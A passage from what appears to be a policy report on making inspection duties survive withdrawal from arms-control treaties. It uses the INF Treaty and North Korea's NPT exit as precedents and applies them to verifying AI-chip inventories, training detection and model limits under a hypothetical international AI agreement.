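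Inspection quotas that fall over time make a long duty easier to accept. They also suit a withdrawal, because the other members have most to fear in the first months after it. However, the INF steps of three and five years would be far too slow for AI, and a quota only allows members to request inspections. Some preparation can happen before a state leaves. INF inspectors received visas valid for at least 24 months, so a visa issued just before a withdrawal could cover the first two years of inspections after it, unless the host cancelled the visa. The host would still have to provide flight clearance, escorts and transport for every visit.

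A permanent post like the one at Votkinsk requires the host's cooperation less often. It also makes a refusal obvious, because the host has to expel inspectors who are already there. But it costs the inspecting side more, and the host has to tolerate foreign officials living outside its factory.

Reciprocity depends most on continued cooperation, so withdrawal would normally end it. The Russian monitors left Magna in 2001, and by 2009 Moscow was insisting that the next treaty allow no foreign monitors on Russian territory. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* pointed out that Russia had none in the United States. That imbalance may not have been Moscow's main reason, but a one-sided duty to admit inspectors would cause the same grievance after a withdrawal. Drafters could let the leaving state keep visiting the remaining members' sites, under the same quota, for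 as long as it admitted their inspectors. It would then lose that access if it refused them. However, the members would be opening their sites to a state that no longer accepted the agreement's limits.

A state can shut inspectors out even while it remains in a treaty. New START provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation without withdrawing, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. The United States formally kept its right to inspect until the treaty expired in February 2026, but could not use that right.

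## Nuclear safeguards after North Korea's exit

North Korea expelled inspectors while it was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, it announced that it was leaving. It was the first state to leave, and its right to do so on those terms is still disputed. Its departure also ended the main agreement that had let inspectors in. Governments and former officials have since proposed several ways to make inspection duties outlast membership, and North Korea is the obvious case to test them on.

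### Two notices, ten years apart

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are the inspections, seals, cameras and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. They have 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. Inspections began in 1992, and inspectors soon found signs of plutonium that the government had not declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste stores, refused a special inspection in February 1993, and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March.

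The treaty requires three months' notice, so the withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June. On 11 May the UN Security Council invited North Korea to honour its safeguards agreement, with China and Pakistan abstaining. One day before the deadline, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend the withdrawal, according to a United Nations account.

Nobody settled what a suspended withdrawal notice meant. The IAEA considered the safeguards agreement fully in force. North Korea argued, in a letter that the United Nations (1994) circulated, that the agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993. It let inspectors do little more than maintain their seals and cameras. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its main reactor at Yongbyon, and inspectors lost the chance to work out how much plutonium the reactor had made. That October it agreed with the United States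 to freeze the reactor and related plants in return for new power reactors and fuel oil. Inspectors then stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze.

The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. The United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it declared an "automatic and immediate" withdrawal, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

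The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied that a withdrawal takes three months. Kirgis, in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003), was less sure, because the treaty words the notice as a promise, not as a condition of leaving. A state that breaks the promise might owe compensation but still be out of the treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003) gave 10 April as the effective date, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls that the generally held view. The treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on the matter. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, which goes further than the IAEA's account. In May 2026, North Korea's UN envoy still insisted that the treaty did not bind his country (Euronews, *North Korea not bound by nuclear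 non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*, 2026).

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board found North Korea in further breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea was still a party to the treaty if its withdrawal took effect in April, but if it took effect in January, the agreement had ended a month before the board's finding. A survival clause would have the same problem, because the period it covers would start on the disputed withdrawal date. Drafters could avoid this by making the full notice period a condition of withdrawal and by allowing a state to cancel a notice but not pause it.

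### Why inspection rights lapsed

North Korea's 1992 safeguards agreement followed the IAEA's model for comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, which covers all of a country's nuclear material in peaceful use. Under this model, an agreement remains in force only "as long as the State is party to" the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that leaves the treaty therefore ends its inspections too, without having to withdraw from a second agreement.

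An older kind of agreement, the item-specific agreement, covers only listed materials, equipment or plants. It follows INFCIRC/66, which predates the treaty, and its duration does not depend on treaty membership. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have item-specific agreements. When a country with one later concludes a comprehensive agreement, the model for comprehensive agreements allows the older agreement to be suspended while the newer one is in force. In principle, the older agreement revives if the newer one ends.

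How long inspections last under the older safeguards agreements depends on what each agreement provides, although people who want inspections to continue after withdrawal often describe these agreements as permanent. INFCIRC/66, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), is binding only when an agreement incorporates it. Paragraph 16 calls it "desirable" that agreements provide for continued safeguards on the plutonium and similar material that a safeguarded programme produces. Paragraph 26 releases material from safeguards when a state has returned it to its supplier, used it up or diluted it beyond use, or when the conditions of the agreement no longer apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise".

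Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards also cover material produced "in or by the use of" safeguarded material, so a state cannot escape inspection by turning inspected uranium into plutonium. Drafters who want a duty to cover copies of an AI model and models derived from it could start from that rule.

North Korea signed one of these older agreements in 1977, for a small Soviet-supplied research reactor at Yongbyon, and the 1992 agreement suspended it. In *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020), Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, concludes that the 1977 agreement should legally have revived when North Korea left the treaty, but that it stayed dormant. Carlson also describes how inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a new political deal and monitored the frozen plants for 21 months. North Korea did not let them apply safeguards to the research reactor, the one site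 there where they arguably still had a treaty right to inspect.

This is close to a direct test of an inspection right that survives withdrawal, and the right led to no inspections. The test was small, though, because the 1977 agreement did not cover the reactor that produced most of North Korea's plutonium. Other governments therefore had little reason to try to revive the agreement.

### Proposals to keep safeguards in force

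Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea withdrew, proposed in *Strengthening the Non-proliferation Regime* (2008) that states conclude item-specific agreements for their enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make the explosive material for a bomb. These agreements would take effect only if a state withdrew or its comprehensive agreement otherwise stopped applying. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan would go first.

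Under the proposal, an item-specific safeguards agreement must be in force before a supplier ships enrichment or reprocessing technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, requires buyers of this technology to give assurances of "effective safeguards in perpetuity". Goldschmidt (2015), in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, reports that officials from several member countries meant to apply this by having the buyer promise to conclude an item-specific agreement if its comprehensive one ended. He is surely right that it is unrealistic to expect a new signature from a government that has just expelled its inspectors. The item-specific agreement adds almost no burden while the comprehensive one lasts, since the IAEA carries out no extra inspections under it.

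Governments made their own proposals at the treaty's five-yearly review conferences and the meetings that prepare for them. The proposals cover different objects. A useful test of each is whether it would have covered the reactor that made North Korea's plutonium. North Korea built that reactor itself from a published British design and probably fuelled it from its own mines, according to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*.

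| Proposal | What would stay restricted after withdrawal | The Yongbyon reactor |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2004 | Materials, plants and technology acquired from others during membership, which the state would also return | Probably not covered |
| Germany, 2004 | Equipment, technology and know-how obtained because of membership | Arguable |
| European Union, 2005 | All materials, equipment, technology and facilities developed for peaceful purposes | Covered, if its purpose was peaceful |
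| Goldschmidt, 2008 and 2015 | Enrichment and reprocessing plants first, whoever built them | Not at first, but the reprocessing plant would be |
| Resolution 1887, 2009 | Supplied material and equipment, and bomb-usable material made with them | Probably not covered |

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887 at a summit on 24 September 2009. The full text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, which is the ordinary rule on accrued liability (paragraph 17). It also encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back what they had supplied (paragraph 18) and urged them to make continued safeguards a condition of sale (paragraph 20).

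The words "encourages" and "urges" in the resolution create no duty. Goldschmidt points out that the Council did not adopt it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which the Council uses to impose binding measures, and that the paragraph on continued safeguards does not cover anything a country builds for itself. If an AI agreement's surviving duties covered only imported chips, it would have the same gap for any member that made its own.

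These proposals have had little practical effect. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, recalls privately urging senior American officials in March 2014 to include item-specific agreements in the nuclear deal they were negotiating with Iran. The 2015 deal did not include them.

### The objection from sovereignty

Governments argued about limits on withdrawal while they were still negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests let a party leave by giving notice to the others. When American and Soviet negotiators adapted that clause for the new treaty in 1967, they added that a leaving state must also notify the Security Council and explain its reasons. Brazil complained that these additions narrowed the right to withdraw, but they stayed in the treaty. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the Soviet delegate agreed that the additions did so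 and defended them by citing the Council's responsibility for international peace.

Brazil was objecting to sending the withdrawal notice to one more recipient and explaining the decision in writing. A government with that view of withdrawal would object far more to inspections that continued after it left. It could cite Article X of the treaty, under which a state withdraws "in exercising its national sovereignty" and decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving. It would also have reason to distrust how others might read the clause, since Bunn and Rhinelander conclude from the same history that the Security Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

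Some proposals restrict the right to withdraw more than others. Germany also wanted members to agree that a state in breach of the treaty could not withdraw at all. Goldschmidt (2020), in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, accepts that nobody can deny the right to leave, but his item-specific agreements restrict what a state may do with certain plants afterwards. A sceptical government could answer that this differs little from denying withdrawal, because the freedom to use its own plants is most of what it would gain by leaving. That seems a fair description of the effect, but a state that signs such an agreement has consented to it. It is harder to argue that a state has consented when the Security Council imposes the same duty without its agreement.

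Another objection is that safeguards treat countries unequally. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their plants to offer for inspection, while other members must accept safeguards on everything. Goldschmidt concedes that states are less likely to respect a rule they consider a double standard or neocolonial. He therefore wants the nuclear powers, and the exporting countries with enrichment plants, to accept permanent safeguards before pressing others to do so.

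### What a surviving right would have changed in 2003

A safeguards agreement designed to survive withdrawal would not have kept inspectors at Yongbyon, because North Korea expelled them while its existing agreement was, in the IAEA's view, fully binding. Access had depended on what North Korea received in return. Inspectors stayed from 1994 to 2002, while it was getting fuel oil and the promise of reactors. They returned in 2007, without a working safeguards agreement, as part of a deal on economic aid and security.

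The effect on the legal case against North Korea would also have been modest. The IAEA's board had found North Korea in breach in 1993, and did so again in February 2003. Kirgis explains that the Security Council could have imposed sanctions even without a breach, by treating a lawful withdrawal as a threat to peace.

A surviving right would matter much more against a state that left with a clean record. Suppose a member keeps every rule, gives three months' notice and expels the inspectors only after its withdrawal takes effect. It could then use its inspected plants to make weapons without violating any treaty, as Goldschmidt warns. If an item-specific agreement were in force, the same expulsion would be a breach that the IAEA could report to the Security Council at once. A state that wanted to avoid the breach would have to build new plants, which would give other governments time to react.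 The delay would be shorter under an AI agreement if a large data centre can be built in four months, the figure Finke cites.

A continuing duty could also give inspectors time to finish their work. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's original declaration, even with full cooperation, which is at least twelve times the treaty's notice period. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposes a UN resolution obliging any state that withdraws to accept routine inspections until the IAEA finds it fully compliant. Inspectors would then have as long as they needed, but the duty would have no fixed end, and a state that suspected the inspectors of bias would fear never being released.

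The response to North Korea was slow because of the Security Council, not the inspectors. The IAEA's board demanded cooperation ten days after the expulsion and referred the case to the Council on 12 February 2003. The Council took eight weeks to express "concern". It condemned North Korean missile launches in July 2006 but imposed no sanctions until that October, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and 45 months after it announced its withdrawal. Goldschmidt blames mainly China, which feared that harsh sanctions would bring down the North Korean government, send refugees across the border and unite Korea under an American ally. An inspection right that survived withdrawal would not have eased those fears.

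Goldschmidt proposes that the Security Council decide in advance that any notice of withdrawal from the treaty is a threat to peace. On receiving a notice, the Council would meet immediately to choose the measures that will apply when the state leaves. The five permanent members would also declare that none of them intended to veto sanctions alone. That declaration would not be binding, and two members could still veto sanctions together without contradicting it. An AI agreement could avoid the need for a vote by specifying the response in its text. For example, it could require members to stop selling chips to a former member on the day it turns inspectors away.

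## Continued inspection of declared data centres

Scher and colleagues try to avoid the need to inspect a former member. Their draft agreement requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the leaving state must hand over its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them under supervision. If this worked, inspectors would have nothing left to inspect. But a government that leaves because it wants to train a forbidden model is unlikely to give up the machines it needs, and it would be hard to make the United States or China comply. If a state refuses, the draft relies on what it calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware.

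A survival clause for inspections would instead cover a state that withdraws and keeps its chips. The compute limit would no longer bind that state, so a large training run would not break any rule. Inspectors would give the other members early warning by reporting how many chips the state has, where they are, and whether it has started training on them. The state would be in breach only if it refused entry, tampered with equipment or moved listed chips without reporting it.

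### A draft clause

Such a clause might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. For three years after its withdrawal takes effect, a state shall admit the agreement's inspectors to every data centre that it had declared, or should have declared, by that date.
2. On that date the verifiers shall close an inventory of the AI chips at those sites, listing the type, serial number, rack and network connections of each.
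3. Inspectors may make 24 visits in the first year, 12 in the second and 6 in the third.
4. The verifiers shall announce each visit 24 hours before it begins and name the site 12 hours before.
5. The state shall report any plan to move, sell or scrap a listed chip 14 days in advance. The duty to admit inspectors follows the chip to its new site.

The closing inventory would be a checked copy of the last register the state gave the verifiers, so most of it would already exist. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member registers its clustered chips, with serial numbers where available, and updates the register every 90 days. The words "or should have declared" cover a site that the state hid while it was a member, so inspectors who learn of it later have a right to enter. The clause should name the body that rules on whether such a site met the definition.

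If the state has 60 declared sites and inspectors choose among them at random, each site has a 40 per cent chance of a visit in the first year, 20 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. The INF quotas also fell, but each level lasted much longer. Random choice wastes visits if a few sites hold most of the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. With 24 visits in the first year, inspectors could go to each of the ten largest sites twice and still have four visits left for the other 50.

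Inspectors would have 12 hours between naming a site and arriving, because Scher and colleagues suggest that a declared site be at most 12 hours from an international airport. This would give the state little time to bring back missing chips. To return a thousand H100s, crews would have to disconnect 125 eight-chip servers, drive them back and reinstall them. If verifiers had sealed the racks at the closing inventory, the state would also have to explain the broken seals.

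Under the same draft, members need approval before they move chips. A state that has left would not accept such a veto, so the clause requires it only to give notice. A sale abroad is harder to handle because the clause cannot bind the buyer's government. If the buyer is in a member state, the chips enter that state's register. If the buyer is elsewhere, the verifiers learn little more than who has the chips, unless the clause forbids such sales.

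A state could easily hide the diversion of working chips by reporting them as scrapped. Scher and colleagues count a broken chip as a working one until the verifiers certify its destruction, and a survival clause should keep that rule. Inspectors can also use failure rates as a rough check on the state's reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, so a report of 1,000 failures would justify a visit.

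### Checking that the chips are there

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a site held 10,000 chips when the state withdrew, and the state has since moved 1,000 of them to a hidden building. Each serial number drawn at random from the inventory has a one in ten chance of belonging to a missing chip, so 29 draws give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the state has moved only 100 chips, they need about 300 draws for the same chance. Inspectors must pick serial numbers from the inventory and then look for those chips, because a sample taken from the racks can't include chips that have been removed.

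A serial-number sticker is weak evidence that a server is genuine. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later fooled US Commerce Department auditors. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one of the three has pleaded guilty, while a co-founder of the company denies the charges.

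A government could do this better than the company that allegedly did it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them against a list sent in advance, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test uses the secret key built into each advanced chip. The inspector sends the chip a challenge that only a chip with the right key can answer correctly. The chip has to be switched on, and inspectors have to trust whoever installed the key, which is a problem if the withdrawing state makes its own chips.

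*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another check, power accounting, which compares a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. If the meter shows 13, the site may contain undeclared chips. If it shows 7, some chips are missing or idle, and inspectors have to visit to find out which. Meters can run between visits, so they can also help inspectors decide where to go next.

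### Telling whether the chips are training a model

A day's notice gives operators little time to move servers but plenty of time to change what the servers are running. Operators can stop a training run in seconds, save their progress and have the chips answering ordinary user requests when the inspectors arrive. A visit therefore reveals little about what the chips did the day before. Verifiers would need instruments that stay in the building or the site's logs, which a separate duty could require operators to keep.

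Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. The agreement could require members to keep those links slow. A state that withdrew would then have to rewire a data centre before using it for a large training run, and inspectors could see the new cables. This check will become less reliable as developers learn to train over slower connections.

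The chip's electricity supply shows more directly what the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their classifier distinguished training a model from running one and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training was especially recognisable by the step that updates the model's internal settings.

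An operator can try to disguise that step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against a diluted form of light fine-tuning, though a second test that looked for each update restored it to at least 98 per cent. Kimpson instead records what the permitted work looks like and flags anything that differs. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated training with ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

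The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level. The monitor then missed every window of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of failing. Verifiers should make these recordings early in a state's membership, with their own staff watching what the chips run, because a state that has already given notice of withdrawal has a strong incentive to spoil them. The recordings would also need updating after exit, because new kinds of lawful work would set off constant alarms.

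Nobody has shown that this works across a whole data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip running a very small model. At that rate, probes on 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Verifiers could ignore alarms that do not occur on many chips at once, since a large run uses thousands together, but that also needs to be tested. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines a less intrusive option, a meter that checks a whole site's power draw for the rhythm of one dominant training run. The paper relies on simulated power data, and other kinds of computing can produce a similar pattern.

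*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated classifiers of this kind as ready for use with cooperative operators but not yet against determined cheats. The later experiments narrow that gap but do not close it. Counters built into the chips would be more precise, but the paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A clause written now can rely on counts, seals, power meters and cable checks. It should treat the chip sensors as a trial and let the verifiers replace them as better ones appear.

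A leaving state would have less reason than a member to disguise training, because training would be legal for it. It might still want secrecy, to keep other states from following it or attacking it. If it declares its training, the sensors only have to confirm the declaration.

### Getting in after exit

While a state is a member, the agreement provides the legal basis for everything inspectors do on its territory. If the surviving clause requires only that the state "shall admit inspectors", most of that basis lapses on withdrawal. The state could then admit inspectors in principle while its consulates took six months to issue each visa. The clause should require the state to issue visas during the notice period that stay valid for the whole period of inspections after withdrawal, and should treat a cancelled or delayed visa as a refusal of entry.

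Inspectors also need immunity. They may photograph the inside of a strategic data centre for foreign governments, as a spy would, and after withdrawal only the surviving clause makes this lawful. Immunity for their official acts should continue after the post-withdrawal inspection period ends, as it continued after inspectors' assignments ended under the INF Treaty. Their notes, instruments and recordings also need protection from search.

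A withdrawing state's rivals should not decide when to inspect it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) need the approval of an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China as members. If China withdrew, the United States alone might decide when inspectors entered Chinese buildings. China would be more likely to accept a fixed quota of inspections, with the agreement's technical staff deciding when to use them.

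Careful drafting can solve most of the practical problems with leaving equipment on site. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, so the method is familiar. The clause should say that the verifiers own the cameras and meters, that the host supplies their power, and that a technician may visit within, say, three days if a device fails. These repair visits should not count against the quota. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that the second camera records anyone who covers the first.

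The host will worry more about a data link out of the building than about a camera. The magnetic field around a chip's power cable can reveal the structure of the AI model the chip is running, according to research cited in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), so a sensor installed to detect training might leak part of a trade secret. One remedy is to analyse the readings inside a sealed box on site and send out only a short result, such as "training" or "no training", with a regular signal that the box still works. Inspectors may visit if the signal stops for two days. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, favour using monitoring devices that both sides have vetted and doing the analysis on small secured computers. Much of that equipment does not exist yet, and they expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion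 until it does.

Confidentiality rules written for members may also be wrong for a former member. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This is tolerable while each country receives the other's data. If China withdrew, the United States would keep receiving details of Chinese data centres, while China would receive nothing. A survival clause should keep the raw data with the technical staff and let governments see only findings, such as how many chips are missing, which sites refused entry, or whether a large run has started.

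Inspections of military sites need further limits. The same draft allows less physical access at sensitive facilities, with more automated monitoring. A withdrawing state could claim that all its data centres are sensitive, so the list of sensitive sites should close when the inventory does.

Confidentiality rules would not remove a former member's fear of attack. The draft allows members to strike a former member's chips if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence, and an inspector's report of a huge training run could supply that evidence. Inspections would also keep other governments informed about where the chips are. Most large data centres are already visible from space, but the layout of their racks and power supplies is not. A government that expected an attack would probably refuse inspections regardless of the clause.

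### What the leaving state could ask for

Members could promise not to attack a listed site while the state admits inspectors to it. That would address the state's worst fear, but it would also protect the chips when inspectors had just found them being used for a dangerous run. A weaker promise seems more realistic. Before acting on an inspector's finding, members would present it to the state and allow a few days for the state to stop the run or explain.

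Mutual inspection is the more obvious exchange, but its value depends on why the state left. A government that suspected the others of cheating would want to look inside their data centres, and might rejoin the agreement if it found nothing wrong. One that left to get ahead would learn that its rivals were still holding back. This might persuade it that it had time to be careful, or confirm that it was winning.

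Equal numbers of visits would also produce unequal coverage when one side has more sites. If the former member has 60 sites and the remaining members have 600, 24 visits in each direction would cover 40 per cent of its sites and 4 per cent of theirs. The members would have to accept 240 visits to match its 40 per cent. A sensible compromise would give the former member as many visits as it accepts, limited to counting chips, and the summary results of the members' own inspections. It would lose both if it refused entry to inspectors.

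A state that has withdrawn might value replacement chips more than visits. Scher and colleagues assume that members will refuse to sell chips to outsiders, so a former member's data centres would slowly lose capacity as chips failed. Members could make an exception and supply one chip of the same type for each listed chip that verifiers certify as destroyed. This would not increase the state's stock of chips, and it would give the state a reason to report scrapped chips honestly. A state that makes its own chips would care much less about this offer.

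### Chips outside the inventory

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders stop noticing data centres smaller than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size has large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. One satellite-image classifier discussed in the paper found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

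Satellites would probably miss 1,000 H100s, which are enough for a 10^24 FLOP run in about a month. But if the state took them from a listed site with 10,000 chips, inspectors who checked a sample of 29 serial numbers would probably discover that chips were missing. They might never learn where the chips had gone, but the other governments would know that a hidden site could exist and roughly how large it could be.

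Chips that were never on the list would leave no gap for inspectors to find. The state might have hidden them while it was a member, bought them from smugglers or made them after it left. There could be many such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, which number about 20 million. The researchers could match 15.7 million to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. An agreement that registered chips from the factory would reduce that number over time, but only for chips from factories it could monitor. A state with its own factories could stop admitting monitors to them when it left, unless the inspection clause also covered those factories.

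The state could also build new data centres openly. At the four-month pace Finke cites, a large one could be running well before the end of the first year of inspections, and the clause would give nobody the right to enter it. The listed chips will matter less as they age. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA's reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991.

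Drafters could extend the inspection duty to new sites above 10 megawatts, where satellites provide some independent check on whether the state has declared them. This would make the clause far more useful in its second and third years, but governments would resist it more because it would look much more like continued membership. For smaller sites, the other members would have to rely on intelligence and whistleblowers. They can offer whistleblowers asylum without the leaving state's consent.

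### Lighter duties

A government that rejects full inspection might accept less. The main alternatives demand very different amounts of cooperation:

| Duty | What the former member must do | What others would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | Admit people and protect their equipment | Whether listed chips are present, and some evidence of their use | Easy to refuse, and misses unlisted sites |
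| Remote monitoring | Keep cameras, meters and data links running | Changes at listed sites between visits | Faked or interrupted signals |
| Closing inventory | Nothing after exit | Where the chips were on the last day | Soon out of date |
| Non-interference with satellites | Refrain from blocking or deceiving them | Large new buildings and cooling systems | Cannot see small sites or what chips are doing |

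Remote monitoring avoids most visa problems, but Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspection below a physical visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video of a room. Inspectors can make such fakery harder with unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular server or hold up a code.

They rate two other methods more highly. In the first, trusted servers at known locations send a signal to a chip and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A worldwide network of these servers might cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is cheap for an arms-control measure. In the second, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy. This suits a former member well, because embassies normally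 stay open when a state leaves a treaty unrelated to diplomatic relations, and their staff already have visas and immunity.

Both methods come from export controls, however, where the concern is that chips have crossed a border. A former member would more likely move its chips to another building in the same country. The returned chip would still arrive on time, and the timed reply might look much the same, so the methods' high ratings for detecting smuggling do not apply here. A timing server inside each listed data centre would locate chips more precisely, but the host would have to accept more equipment.

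A closing inventory requires nothing from the state after its last day in the agreement, so a survival clause adds little except a duty not to dispute the record. The inventory's value depends on later evidence. If a defector brings out a photograph of a server in an unknown building, verifiers can match the serial number to the inventory and show that the chip came from a listed site. Without a surviving inspection duty, though, the state would have broken no rule by moving the chip.

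Non-interference is the easiest duty to preserve after withdrawal. Scher and colleagues borrow it from earlier arms treaties. A state may not interfere with the satellites and other remote sensors that members use to check compliance, or deliberately conceal things from them. Satellites need no permission to pass overhead, so a former member complies mostly by leaving them alone. The ban on concealment is harder to apply, since a state could bury a cooling system and claim that it was saving land. But it covers large new sites that an inventory misses, and drafters should keep it even if governments reject every visit. If governments accept some visits, these are best used at the few largest sites in the first year, when the list is still accurate and a thousand missing chips would matter most.

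## Limits on models trained during membership

A trained model is a file that someone can carry out on a memory stick, so inspectors can count every chip in a data centre and still miss it. A survival clause could therefore also restrict the models that a state trained while it was a member. The argument for this is that membership may have made it possible to train them. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only members may operate large clusters of AI chips, and every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body may also authorise runs above the 10^24 FLOP limit for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. A state that used such an exception and then left would take with it a model that the other members had let it build while limiting their own training.

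The closest precedent is the European Union's 2005 working paper on withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It proposed that even plants a state had built for itself stay "restricted to peaceful uses only" after the state left.

A limit on models trained during membership could miss a state's most capable models, which it may have had before it joined. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft caps any further training of these older models at 10^23 FLOP. A survival clause could build on that cap by covering an older model once the state has trained it further as a member.

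### From a ban on release to deletion

The lightest limit would forbid the state to publish a covered model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, but would let it keep using the model. Publication is visible, so verifiers would only have to compare the published file with a reference copy. They may already hold one, since the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body request saved versions of any monitored run, including the finished model. A state that objected to leaving a full copy could leave a fingerprint instead. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) makes one by reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. Verifiers would probably not notice if the state privately gave the weights to an ally.

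A cap on further training would stop the state from training a covered model into a stronger one. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP takes 16 H100s about six months and 10,000 H100s about seven hours. After withdrawal, the state may lawfully train other models, so a sensor that detects training could not show whether the cap had been breached. Inspectors would have to find out which weights the run started from, and the state could show them the wrong file.

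A ban on military use would be even harder to check. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material, because uranium used in a bomb is no longer in storage, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The copy could run on a closed military network that no inspector will ever query, so evidence of a breach would have to come from a defector or an intelligence service.

Continued safety testing requires less of the state than its place on this scale suggests. Under the same draft, officials of the technical body test members' models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. If the clause lets them keep the final copy, they can continue testing it after the state withdraws, for example to learn whether a new way of prompting brings out a dangerous ability. They could not test later versions unless the state handed them over.

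The strictest limit is a requirement to delete the models. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes, so it is easy to copy, and inspectors who watch a technician wipe one disk cannot know how many other copies exist. A deletion clause is probably worse than none, because governments that cheated would keep the model while those that complied would lose it.

### Following one model after exit

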